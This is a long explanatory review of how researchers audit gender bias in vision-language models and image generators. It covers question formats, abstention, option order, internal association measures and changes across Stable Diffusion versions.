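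Chen and colleagues tried a third category in a pilot with 36 pictures each of men, women and people with androgynous faces. The education guesses for androgynous people were almost the same as those for women. Salary guesses differed clearly between androgynous people and men, while the difference between women and men was smaller and compatible with zero. The pilot is too small to be conclusive, but an audit with two categories may miss the group that a model treats most differently.

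Picture sets that label people only as men or women are still in use. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), an audit from October, uses two of them, PAIRS and SocialCounterfactuals, and notes that their labels come from the prompts that generated the pictures. Generated people have no identity to report, so a better generator can't produce self-reported labels. Hall and colleagues suggest working with a stock-photo company to collect pictures of people who state their own pronouns. Auditors could then measure how models treat non-binary people without guessing who is non-binary.

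## How much does the wording of the question decide the answer?

Chen and colleagues got different results from the three tasks in REFLECT with the same pictures. The question therefore affects the result too, and better pictures alone won't make an audit reliable. Most research on question formats uses text models, or pictures with questions that have nothing to do with gender. It shows how a format can distort a score, but seldom how large the distortion is in audits of gender.

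### One picture, four formats

Suppose an auditor has a photograph of a woman in a white coat in a hospital corridor and a matching one of a man. There are four main ways to ask about them:

| Format | Example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?" | Slight leanings | Whether the model would guess without being pushed |
| Multiple choice with "unsure" | The same question with a third option | How often the model guesses, and in which direction | The direction, if it almost never guesses |
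| Rating or number | "How likely is it, from 1 to 5, that this person is a doctor?" | The size of a difference | Opposite errors that cancel in the average |
| Open description | "Describe this picture." | The words a model chooses itself | Associations that it has no reason to mention |

Forced choice is useful when a model would otherwise stay neutral, which is why Marin-Llobet and colleagues used it on figures without visible faces.

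The format of a question can also affect whether a model answers at all. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked models about the income, education, politics and religion of people in photographs. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the multiple-choice questions but answered yes-no questions about which of two people earned more or had more education.

Refusals make older audits hard to reuse. Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 300 prompts from the 22-model audit. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 97% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 98%, and three open models to between 71% and 90%. The researchers count any output unsuitable for comparing groups as a refusal, so these figures may include answers of "unsure". Either way, an auditor who reused the questions on GPT-5 could compare women and men on only about 3% of the answers.

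### From answers to a score

When the answer is a single letter or word, an auditor can score either the probability of each option or the answers themselves. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 51% and 49%, scoring the answers turned a gap of 2 percentage points into one of 100 because the model always gave the likelier option. Many audits instead sample answers at a "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely words. At a temperature of 0.7, the gap in that example would be about 3 points. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) compared the two scoring methods in text models and also found that scoring the answers tends to exaggerate bias.

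Sending a model the same prompt several times shows how much its answer varies when nothing in the prompt changes. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, where a model should always give the same answer. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) sent identical prompts six times each, using medical questions that come with several pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer at least once on 3% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash on 10%. When the researchers shuffled the pictures, the figures were 10% and 14%. Most of Flash's changes after shuffling would therefore probably have happened anyway, but without the identical repeats, all of them could have been attributed to the order of the pictures.

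Open descriptions need a different kind of score. Huang and colleagues collected 16 descriptions of each of 700 photographs and looked for words that were unusually frequent for one group. Many of these words, such as "beard" and "blouse", describe what is visible. "Doctor" is more informative, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-1.6 used it disproportionately for men even though the collection had equal numbers of male and female doctors. However, these were ordinary photographs from a web search, so stethoscopes may have been more visible on the men.

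A second model can also read the text and sort it into categories. Hirota and colleagues used one to extract characters' jobs from stories and to judge which explanations were more technical. It agreed with human annotators about 97% of the time. They didn't give it the gender of the user each story was written for, which limits the influence of its stereotypes. The character's gender might still hint at the user's, though.

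### When most answers are "unsure"

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether people in photographs are good communicators. Of 100 women, 8 get "yes", 2 get "no" and 90 get "unsure". Of 100 men, 2 get "yes", 8 get "no" and 90 get "unsure". The yes-gap is only −6 percentage points, but among the definite answers, 80% are "yes" for women and 20% for men.

The two results are compatible because a group's rate of "yes" is the product of two numbers:

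$$\text{share of "yes"} = \text{share of definite answers} \times \text{share of "yes" among them}.$$

For women this is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and for men 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The gap is 6 points across all the photographs but 60 points across those where the model gives an answer. The overall gap could therefore widen if a new prompt or an update made the model answer more often. The 60-point figure isn't a forecast of that gap, because the few people the model judged may be unusual.

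The larger figure is also much less certain. It is based on 10 definite answers for each gender, and its rough 95% interval runs from 25 to 95 points, compared with about 0 to 12 for the 6-point gap.

Abstention can create a gap too. If the model answers "unsure" for 60 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, and divides its definite answers evenly between "yes" and "no", 20 men and 5 women get "yes". The yes-gap is then 15 points, although the model is no more favorable to men when it gives a definite answer. The auditor needs the shares of "yes", "no" and "unsure" for each gender to tell these cases apart.

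### The same questions in three formats

The most direct evidence on answer formats comes from text-only models. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (August 2026) used 360 questions from BBQ, a collection of very short stories that each end in a question about two people. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a math class, and the question is who is bad at math. Half the stories give enough information to answer the question, and the correct response to the rest is "unknown".

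Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each version of each question ten times. The multiple-choice version used all six orders of the three options. In the rating version, the models rated how far they agreed with a statement about one of the two people, on scales of 2 to 10 points. In the open-ended version, the models wrote free-form answers, and a larger model matched these to the original options.

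For the unsettled stories, BBQ's bias score multiplies the share of definite answers by their lean, meaning the percentage that fit the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. (If "yes" for women and "no" for men were the stereotyped answers in the communication example, the lean would be 60 and the score 6.) Since the study gives both the score and the share of definite answers, the approximate lean follows by division:

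| Model | Multiple choice: score | Definite answers | Lean | Open: score | Definite answers | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 36.5% | 45 | 1.4 | 2.5% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 49.9% | 31 | 7.9 | 19.2% | 41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | 21.0% | 51 | 9.2 | 33.7% | 27 |

When it wrote freely, Mistral went from the most biased of the three models to the least biased because it gave far fewer definite answers. The lean in those answers did not shrink, though its exact size is uncertain because the open score rests on only about 90 of 3,600 answers. Gemma guessed more often when it wrote freely, but its guesses were less stereotyped. A single ranking of the three models would hide both changes.

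When models gave ratings, Gemma's average score was almost exactly zero, but about 24% of its ratings fell far on the stereotyped side, and equally extreme ratings on the other side canceled them. Merzlyakova and colleagues see this as stereotyping hidden by the average. That interpretation may be too strong, because under their scoring rules a model that strongly disagrees with both "The boy is bad at math" and "The girl is bad at math" gets one extreme score in each direction, even though rejecting both is sensible when the story gives no evidence for either. The researchers acknowledge a similar ambiguity. Comparing the two ratings for each story before averaging would help.

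Hirota and colleagues gave models a photograph of their supposed user and found the most bias in stories (27 on a 100-point scale for gender and race combined), less in explanations of technical terms (5) and least in exam questions (1.5). This seems to reverse the previous comparison, but the scores are not strictly comparable, since a story can contain many rare jobs and chance alone will make some of them more common for one group. The two studies may also be compatible, because a model can abstain when asked an open question about a math class, whereas a story needs a character, and the researchers asked for one with a job. Whether the format lets the model abstain may matter more than whether it is open or closed.

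### Example pictures in the prompt

Auditors and users sometimes show a model a few worked examples before the real request so that it copies the examples' style. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (September 2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when the examples show only one gender. They gave six open models, including Phi-3.5-vision and Qwen3-VL-8B, up to eight captioned pictures as examples, showing only men, only women, equal numbers of each, or a random selection.

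The models then captioned 2,130 photographs that each showed one person, half of them women. A caption counted as an error if it named the wrong gender or both genders. The researchers subtracted the error rate for women from the error rate for men, so a negative gap means more mistakes about women. Phi-3.5's gap was −0.09 percentage points with no examples, −1.88 with eight male examples and +2.14 with eight female examples. The examples mainly caused errors about the gender they left out. They barely affected Qwen3-VL, which made few errors of any kind.

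Effects were much larger when a model had to choose between "his" and "her" for people in VisoGender photographs. MiniCPM-o 2.6 started with a gap of −27.5 points, and eight female examples moved it to +27.2. An auditor could therefore report a strong bias in either direction from the same model and photographs.

Choosing examples that resemble the new picture is a common technique, but it did not help. The pool of examples had about twice as many men as women, and the selected examples gave Phi-3.5 a gap of about −2.3, slightly worse than with only male examples. Standard measures of caption quality hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the shift.

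In question answering, the effect seemed to disappear. Three of the models answered 2,112 questions about pictures, and the gender gap differed by at most 1.82 points between the kinds of examples, whether or not the model reasoned first. Xiang and colleagues conclude that gendered examples matter only when the answer itself contains gendered words. A difference of 1.82 points is not negligible beside Phi-3.5's 4-point swing in captioning, so the better evidence for their conclusion is that errors about women and men rose and fell together. But these questions had correct answers, so the result is weak evidence about how examples would affect matters of opinion, such as who looks like a leader. The captioning measure is limited too. It counts a caption that says "person" as correct, so a model could reach a gap of zero without ever naming a gender.

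### Order, labels and paraphrase

Models often favor an option because of its position in the list. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, reversed the options in picture questions for seven open models. This changed between 3.5% and 36% of the answers on most sets of questions, and 30% to 45% on MMMU, a set of college-level problems. Stronger models are less affected by order. Paruchuri and colleagues tested models on questions, many without pictures, with the options in six different orders. ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer at least once on 9% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13%, compared with an average of 36% across 18 models.

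It might seem that order can't affect a gender gap if the auditor uses the same order for everyone. It can, because a strong preference for one position hides other influences. Suppose the log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "no", are

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = a + b,$$

where $a$ is 0.2 for men and −0.2 for women, and $b$ is the effect of position. If $b = 0$, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and a model that always outputs the likelier word says "yes" to every man and "no" to every woman. If listing "yes" first makes $b = 2$, the probabilities are 90% and 86%. The model then says "yes" to everyone and the gap vanishes. If listing "yes" second makes $b = -2$, averaging the log-odds over both orders removes $b$ and recovers the original difference.

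Zhang tested the same idea on longer lists by moving each option through every position. This reduced the number of answers that changed when the options were reversed in all the full-size tests, though only slightly in some. For Merzlyakova's text models, the order of the options directly affected the bias score. On stories that used words like "man" and "woman" rather than names, Mistral scored 7.4 when the order was "unknown", male, female, and 30.7 when "unknown" was in the middle.

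The labels beside the options also affect which answer a model chooses. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-13B chose the label "A" nearly three times as often as expected on hard questions, wherever that option appeared. A question about a stranger's character is hard in the same sense because nothing in the picture answers it. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) changed only the labels and punctuation, for example from "(a)" to "A.", and tested 48 layouts on seven models. Even after they controlled for order, LLaVA-OneVision could move from second-to-last place to first on one set of questions, depending on the layout. This happens partly because some models read a bracket and its letter as a single unit, so the letter they should output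 never appears by itself in the prompt.

Paraphrasing is a more familiar precaution, and the 22-model audit averaged its results over 648 prompt variations. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models about 100 personality traits in 5,010 photographs of faces. They used five wordings, such as "Does the person look [trait]?" and "Do you think the person is [trait]?" The probability of "yes" differed significantly between wordings, but this does not by itself show that wording changes the gap between women and men.

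Their bias score has a further weakness, because a trait counts as biased if any one of the five wordings gives a significant difference (p ≤ 0.05). For a model with no bias, five independent tests would still flag

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

of the traits. (The figure would be lower if the wordings tend to agree.) The models scored between 98 and 100 out of 100, which chance can't explain. But like the scores in the 22-model audit, they don't show how large the gaps are. Nor does the rule reward a model whose gap points the same way in every wording, which would be better evidence of a stable association.

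Some paraphrases also reveal that the test is about gender. Gao and Kreiss gave text models a physical attribute, such as long hair, and asked either for the first word that came to mind or for the first "gendered pronoun". Mentioning gender generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. A test whose prompt mentions gender may therefore underestimate how often a model defaults to male in ordinary use.

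### Reasons before and after the answer

In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) showed five small models 420 faces and had them choose from 32 occupations, with or without an explanation. The gender skew remained when the models had to explain their choices, although asking for reasons might have exposed the lack of evidence. "Homemaker" still went mostly to women and "business owner" mostly to men. Most of the peaks were lower with explanations, but some of the numbers are tiny, such as those for "criminal", which fell from 8 to 5 of about 2,100 answers.

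This experiment tested justification rather than reasoning, because the prompt required the occupation before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't change the answer. The explanations were also unreliable. One model cited a smile as its reason both for calling a man an engineer and for calling a woman a homemaker.

In the study of text models, telling the model to explain its reasoning raised the share of "unknown" answers to ambiguous stories from 55% to 78% for Gemma and from 95% to nearly 100% for Mistral. Only Mistral's bias score fell significantly. Asking for reasoning seems to increase abstention more reliably than it removes bias, but the evidence is limited, and little of it concerns gender in pictures.

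### What a sound set of questions includes

- An "unsure" option, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" reported separately for women and men. Mistral's score fell from 16.4 to 1.4 while its lean stayed just as strong.
- A second task in which the model can't simply decline, such as writing a story. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 97% of the older audit's questions.
- Every order of the options, or at least a full rotation, since order alone moved Mistral's score from 7.4 to 30.7.
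- More than one style of label, because punctuation was enough to take LLaVA-OneVision from near the bottom of a ranking to the top.
- Several wordings that don't mention gender, with the signed gap for each. Gao and Kreiss show why the word "gendered" is risky, and counting any significant wording could flag up to about 23% of traits in an unbiased model.
- Identical repeats, to measure the noise that made Gemini 3 Flash change 10% of its answers without any change in the prompt.
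- No example pictures, unless the product uses them. Eight examples were enough to reverse MiniCPM's gap.
- Reasons before the answer, if the auditor wants to test reasoning, since Desai and colleagues' format could only produce justifications.

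## Does a neutral answer mean that the bias is gone?

An assistant that writes "the person" about someone whose gender it can't see has answered well, but the answer doesn't show why it is neutral. The model may associate the picture with neither gender, or it may have an association that it has learned not to express. In the second case, the association could still appear under a different prompt or in another program that reuses the model's internal vectors.

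In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by comparing four open models' answers about pictures with the gender associations in the models' internal representations of the same pictures.

### Hairdressers without faces

The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate more than 800 pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, about 60 for each. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then described what each person was doing. Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 stayed neutral in nearly every case. LLaVA-1.6 sometimes named a gender, usually male, and called 80% of the delivery drivers men.

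The models stopped giving neutral answers when the researchers asked them to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. The table shows how often each model guessed "male".

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
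| Waiter | 70% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

This is the male default, the tendency to assume someone is a man when their gender can't be seen. Guesses were mostly "male" for several jobs held mostly by women, but were not mostly "female" for any job held mostly by men. The "male" guesses can't be defended as accurate, because a model that recognized a hairdresser and relied on US labor statistics would guess "female" every time.

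However, few users would ask the question this way, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe it as a controlled probe, not a deployment scenario. The wording may also create part of the effect, because the question names "male" before "female" and the order of options can change a model's answer. A forced guess may have little in common with a model's ordinary output. In its free descriptions, for example, LLaVA called 27% of the hairdressers women and 8% men, but when it had to guess, it called 97% of them men.

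The researchers also asked Qwen2-VL to list visual cues before guessing. For one florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the occupation is not gender-specific, then guessed "male". Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the stereotype and overrides it. A single example can't establish that, especially since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

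### Do the figures look male?

The models may have been responding to how the generated figures looked rather than to their jobs. They called between 12% and 42% of the pilots female but at most 2% of the waiters, although women are far more common among waiters. Neither a stereotype nor the labor statistics would lead them to call pilots female more often than waiters. A more likely reason is that the pilots and waiters differ in build, posture or clothes.

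The generator could have introduced such differences. If it tends to draw a male body when asked for a faceless worker, "male" is a reasonable guess. The annotator removed obvious signs of gender, but asking many people to guess the gender of every figure would be a stronger check. If people also called 90% of the hairdressers men, the models' answers would match how people see the figures.

People have the same habit. Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015), in *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, showed 228 students drawings of adults with short hair, loose clothes and no explicit signs of gender. The students could answer "male", "female" or "I don't know". They called most of the figures male and chose "I don't know" only 6% to 8% of the time. The excess of "male" over "female" answers shrank by 32 percentage points when the drawing included a child, and by 39 points when the adult was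 helping the child. Three of the four models were therefore more cautious than the students when the models were not forced to guess.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated part of their study on one model with real photographs, ten per condition, and report that the results closely matched those for the generated pictures. But the photographs showed construction workers and people in scrubs. Qwen2-VL had called all the generated construction workers male and most of the nurses female, so results for these jobs can't tell us whether it also defaults to "male" in real photographs of hairdressers or florists.

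Clothing color clearly affects the models' internal associations. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink cut Qwen2-VL's internal association with men by about half. Its association of nurses with women was more than twice as strong with pink scrubs as with blue ones. A picture that hides a person's face and body can evidently still contain cues that a model has learned to connect with gender.

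Text is another possible source of the default. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, analyzed word vectors learned from 630 billion words of web text. Words such as "person" and "humanity" shared more of their contexts with male words than with female ones, and the difference was medium-sized. Words for women were closer to feminine traits than to masculine ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. A model trained on such text could treat a person as a man by default, and as a woman only when there is evidence for it.

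Outside AI, this habit causes practical harm. *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes* gives the example of heart disease, where assuming that patients are mostly men delays women's treatment.

### Gendered words near a picture patch

To look for bias inside the model rather than in its answers, Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS. It builds on a technique from *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) for describing what the vector of a picture patch represents. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through a language model and stored the vector of each word in its context. They looked for stored vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the patch's vector. In their example, a patch showing a building was closest to "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

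LALS uses a balanced list of gendered words instead, such as "mother" and "father". It finds the $k = 20$ entries nearest to each patch $t$ at layer $\ell$, where a layer is one of the successive steps in which the model updates its vectors. The patch's score is

$$\text{LALS}(t, \ell) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male word. If 14 of the nearest words are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4.

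The score for the whole picture is the average of the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. In a picture with 200 patches, the average would cover ten. If eight scored 0.4 and two scored −0.6, the picture would score 0.2 and lean female.

Several checks suggest that LALS picks up gender. In a kitchen scene, the score was close to zero with nobody present, turned male when the researchers added a man, and female when they added a woman. With both present, the male and female signals appeared on the right people. Ten pictures without people had an average score of 0.001. Shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal, and using 10 or 50 neighbors instead of 20 changed the measured difference between genders by less than 15%.

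The researchers also compared LALS with a probe, a simple classifier that they trained to recognize gender from the patch vectors of 200 pictures in which it was visible. The probe was up to 97% accurate on such pictures. On pictures with hidden gender, its estimates correlated with LALS at 0.52, which means the two measures share only about a quarter of their variation. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies that this comparison used roughly 30 pictures, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. LALS and the probe probably measure something in common, but a LALS score for a single picture gives little information.

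### A female association that fades

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then followed the scores through the layers. Firefighters and construction workers leaned male from the first layers to the last. Nurses and makeup artists leaned female throughout, most strongly about three quarters of the way through the network. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers also leaned female in the middle layers, but their scores collapsed near the end and in some cases became slightly male. The models mostly guessed "male" for these jobs. They did not mostly guess "female" for any job that leaned male internally.

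The researchers conclude that the late layers act as a filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. The grouping of jobs behind this conclusion is less certain for some jobs than for others. For the four models combined, 53% of the guesses about preschool teachers were "male", so the majority would have been female if nine of the 240 guesses had been different.

Safety training doesn't seem to have created the pattern, since Qwen2-VL already showed a milder form of it before instruction tuning. In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. They asked models which gender does a job better and offered answers such as "both". Fairness peaked in the middle layers and fell again in the last ones.

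A simpler process could also produce the rise and fall in LALS. If all patch vectors drifted toward male words by 0.3 in the late layers, a florist's picture would go from 0.3 to zero, and a firefighter's from −0.4 to −0.7. On a graph, the female association would seem to vanish while the male one grew, although both scores had shifted by the same amount. Scoring pictures without people at every layer would help distinguish a general drift from a filter.

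The technique used to match patches with words also affects the results. Krojer and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge whether the words nearest to a patch described the picture. GPT-5 judged that they did for 68% of patches with LatentLens, but for only 32% and 24% with two older techniques. Patch vectors from the early layers also most closely resembled word vectors from the middle layers. A LALS curve may therefore depend partly on which word vectors the auditor compares the patches with. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this.

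The patch vectors in the last layers also do not reliably show what influences the answer. These models compute the answer at the end of the prompt, using information that the text vectors take from the patch vectors across the layers. Once the text vectors have that information, later changes to the patch vectors have little effect on the answer, and their final values have none. The female association could fade from the patch vectors and still influence the guess, or it could be outweighed in the text vectors, which this analysis did not cover.

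### Does the association cause the answer?

A model can hold information that it never uses. To test whether Qwen2-VL uses the association, Marin-Llobet and colleagues altered its patch vectors in the middle of the network. They first removed the component that separates female words from male ones. With 20 pictures per job, "female" guesses fell from 13 to 6 for nurses, from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers and from 10 to 8 for librarians, and stayed at zero for firefighters.

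They then did the reverse for three jobs that lean female internally but that the models mostly call male. They took the average difference between pictures of visible women and pictures of visible men and added it to the patch vectors. Guesses of "female" rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. LLaVA responded in much the same way.

Removing the female association is a more informative test than adding one. Adding the features of visible women to a picture should make a model answer "female" even if it didn't associate the original picture with women. Removing the association can change the guess only if it was contributing, which it evidently was, at least for nurses. The result for librarians is based on only two pictures. The drop for preschool teachers also suggests that the supposed filter lets some of the female association through.

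Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, studied causes more broadly. Their September paper covers eight models and uses photographs of people whose gender is visible. They asked, for example, whether there was a male nurse in the photo, and then asked the same about a female nurse. While the model processed the question with the wrong gender, they replaced the activations of one layer, meaning the numbers it computes, with a blend that included activations from the original question. The effect of a layer is the resulting change in the answer:

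$$\text{effect} = Y(\text{reversed question}) - Y(\text{reversed question with replaced activations}),$$

where $Y$ measures how strongly the model favors "yes".

Replacement had the largest effects in the deeper layers of the language model. On one photo collection, the last language layer of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model accounted for 65% of the total effect of changing the gender word, compared with 33% for the first language layer. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the natural effect, or how much a layer passes on when nobody interferes, and report that it was close to zero. They conclude that a model can represent gender without using it.

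This seems to limit what one can infer from LALS, because an association inside a model may not affect its answers. But the evidence for the natural effect is inconsistent, because the main tables contradict the text by listing natural effects for LLaVA-1.5 nearly as large as the forced ones.

The study also attributes about a third of the total effect to each vision layer, which is puzzling because the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 processes the picture without access to the question. Its activations should be the same for both questions, so replacing them should change nothing. This discrepancy suggests that the study's estimates contain a constant error. If so, the first language layer contributes almost nothing, while the deeper ones still contribute.

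Zhao and colleagues then weakened six layers of this model to see whether those with large effects were also the best places to reduce bias. The correlation was only 0.33, though with six layers, almost any true relationship could have produced that figure. But weakening the layer with the second-largest effect barely changed the bias score. The researchers warn against using such maps to choose which layers to modify.

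The September study therefore supports the general point that internal activations can change an answer, but it limits how far we can infer that they do. It neither confirms nor refutes the finding about florists and hairdressers, because it changed a word in the question and used pictures in which gender was visible. The two studies don't settle which part of a model is responsible. Marin-Llobet and colleagues trace the associations to the vision encoder, while Zhao and colleagues find the language layers most sensitive. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) found that the image module of an object detector contributed over twice as much bias as the text module. These studies intervened on different things in different systems, so they don't necessarily conflict.

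### Visible answers and hidden associations

Some people think that only the answers should count, since users never see a model's internal representations. They see an internal association between hairdressing and women as knowledge that a model needs to answer questions about the workforce or to recognize a stereotype. Research on race supports part of this argument. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) warns that suppressing a sensitive concept inside a model can make it worse at detecting bias.

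Internal measures also don't reliably predict behavior. An auditor who saw only the LALS scores for florists would have expected the models to guess "female". In text models, the connection between internal and expressed stereotypes varies in strength. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 in a chat version of LLaMA 2, but a weaker match in the older model BERT.

The opposing view is that when a model answers one prompt neutrally, its fairness is fragile. Lan and colleagues found that models often chose a fair answer even though their probabilities strongly favored one group, so a small change could change the answer.

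The best evidence for this view comes from text models. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) had three models continue sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and then trained them on examples meant to reduce gender bias. In one model, the gap between male and female continuations for electricians shrank from 90 percentage points to 17. The internal associations between gender and profession weakened slightly, but the professions stayed in much the same order. The old gaps returned when the researchers asked for a description that reflected the gender roles of the 1950s.

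That prompt is a poor test, because an unbiased model that knew some history could also follow the instruction. The researchers' request for a bedtime story about a nurse or an electrician is a better test, because parents might well make such a request and nothing in it invites a stereotype. The training did not reduce the bias at all in those stories.

This result weakens the case for judging a model by its neutral answers. Judging it by what users see is still reasonable, because an auditor who had asked for stories would have found the bias without examining the model's internals. Internal measures can help auditors decide where to look, but for a chat assistant, testing more kinds of requests is the more direct remedy.

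The argument for measuring bias inside a model is stronger when another system reuses the model's vectors. Image search and ranking tools can use these vectors directly, and training the model to word its answers carefully does not then keep its associations from affecting the results. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied three CLIP-type models in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. They measured how closely each model associated race and gender groups with pleasant or unpleasant content, and compared this with what the model retrieved in searches. The average correlation between the two was 0.83.

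The two measurements agree partly because both depend on the same distances between vectors. Those distances also determine the search results, which makes the internal measure useful here. The connection may weaken if developers train the model further for a new task. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which internal bias was a poor predictor of bias after such training.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues tried the same test with their own pictures. For each picture of a faceless worker, they searched a small gallery of visible women and men for the nearest matches. Between 70% and 80% of the matches for florists and preschool teachers were women, compared with almost none for construction workers. They call this result preliminary, partly because the women in the gallery were indoors and the men outdoors. If it holds up, the same model could call a faceless florist a man in a chat but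 match the same florist with women in an image search.

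## Are newer models fairer in the people they draw?

A model describing a florist whose face isn't visible can write "the person", but a model drawing a florist usually has to include a face and a body. If the request doesn't mention gender, some part of the product determines which gender the florist appears to be. Whether newer products do this more fairly depends partly on which part researchers test.

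### Who fills in the missing details

In many products, a language model rewrites the request before the image generator receives it. "A photo of a surgeon" might become "a surgeon in his fifties, in green scrubs, under bright lights", and the word "his" would make the surgeon male. If the rewritten request doesn't specify a gender, the generator relies on patterns from its training pictures. Filters can then skew the results further if they block more pictures of one gender.

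Developers have also used this stage to counter bias. In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a system-level technique for requests such as "firefighter" that describe a person without giving race or gender. A year later, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* described how ChatGPT rewrote requests for DALL·E 3. In an early trial, the people pictured were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe more diverse people. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reported that ChatGPT's instructions were to specify gender and race without bias, especially for occupations.

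A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $r_m$ and $r_w$ be the shares of rewritten requests that name a man or a woman, and let $d$ be the share of men that the generator draws when the text leaves gender open. If the generator always follows the text, then

$$\text{share of men} = r_m + (1 - r_m - r_w)\,d.$$

Suppose $d$ is 90%, so that 90% of the pictures show men when requests are not rewritten. If the language model writes "man" into 30% of requests and "woman" into another 30%, the share falls to 66%, although the generator is as skewed as before. A new version of a product can therefore look fairer because of a change in its instructions.

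*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines this step in DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Users typically can't turn it off, and they can see the revised text only through the programming interface. To isolate its effect, the researchers gave original and revised requests to two open generators that don't rewrite requests, and kept all other settings the same. They found that the revisions themselves caused stereotyped pictures. The study covers countries and cultures, so it doesn't show how often rewriting adds "he" or "she", but the same experiment would work for gender.

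### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Comparing open generators avoids this complication because researchers can run them without a rewriting step. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, from SD 1.5 to SD 3 Medium. Each version produced 2,000 pictures, 20 for each combination of 20 occupations and five gender-neutral wordings. A program called DeepFace then labeled each person as a man or a woman.

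The table shows the share of men. The last row follows from the other published figures.

| Occupations | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium | US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 77% | 77% | 81% | 70% | 50% |
| Ten historically female | 60% | 59% | 66% | 45% | 19% |
| Ten historically male | 94% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 80% |

The overall figures have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the rise for SDXL and the drop for SD 3 Medium are unlikely to be chance. But the drop comes almost entirely from historically female jobs. SD 3 Medium draws more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots are men, up from 80–88% in earlier versions. The newest version therefore doesn't help users who want to see women in jobs where they are rare. Gupta and Brown also averaged how far each job was from an even split, and by that measure SD 3 Medium (29.1 points)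 is no better than SD 1.5 (28.9).

Some models drew mostly men in jobs held mostly by women. Women made up 22% of the social workers that SD 2.1 drew, compared with 82% in the workforce, and 31% of the hair stylists that SDXL drew, compared with 92%. Nearly half of scientists are women in the US figures, but 82% to 99% of the scientists drawn were men.

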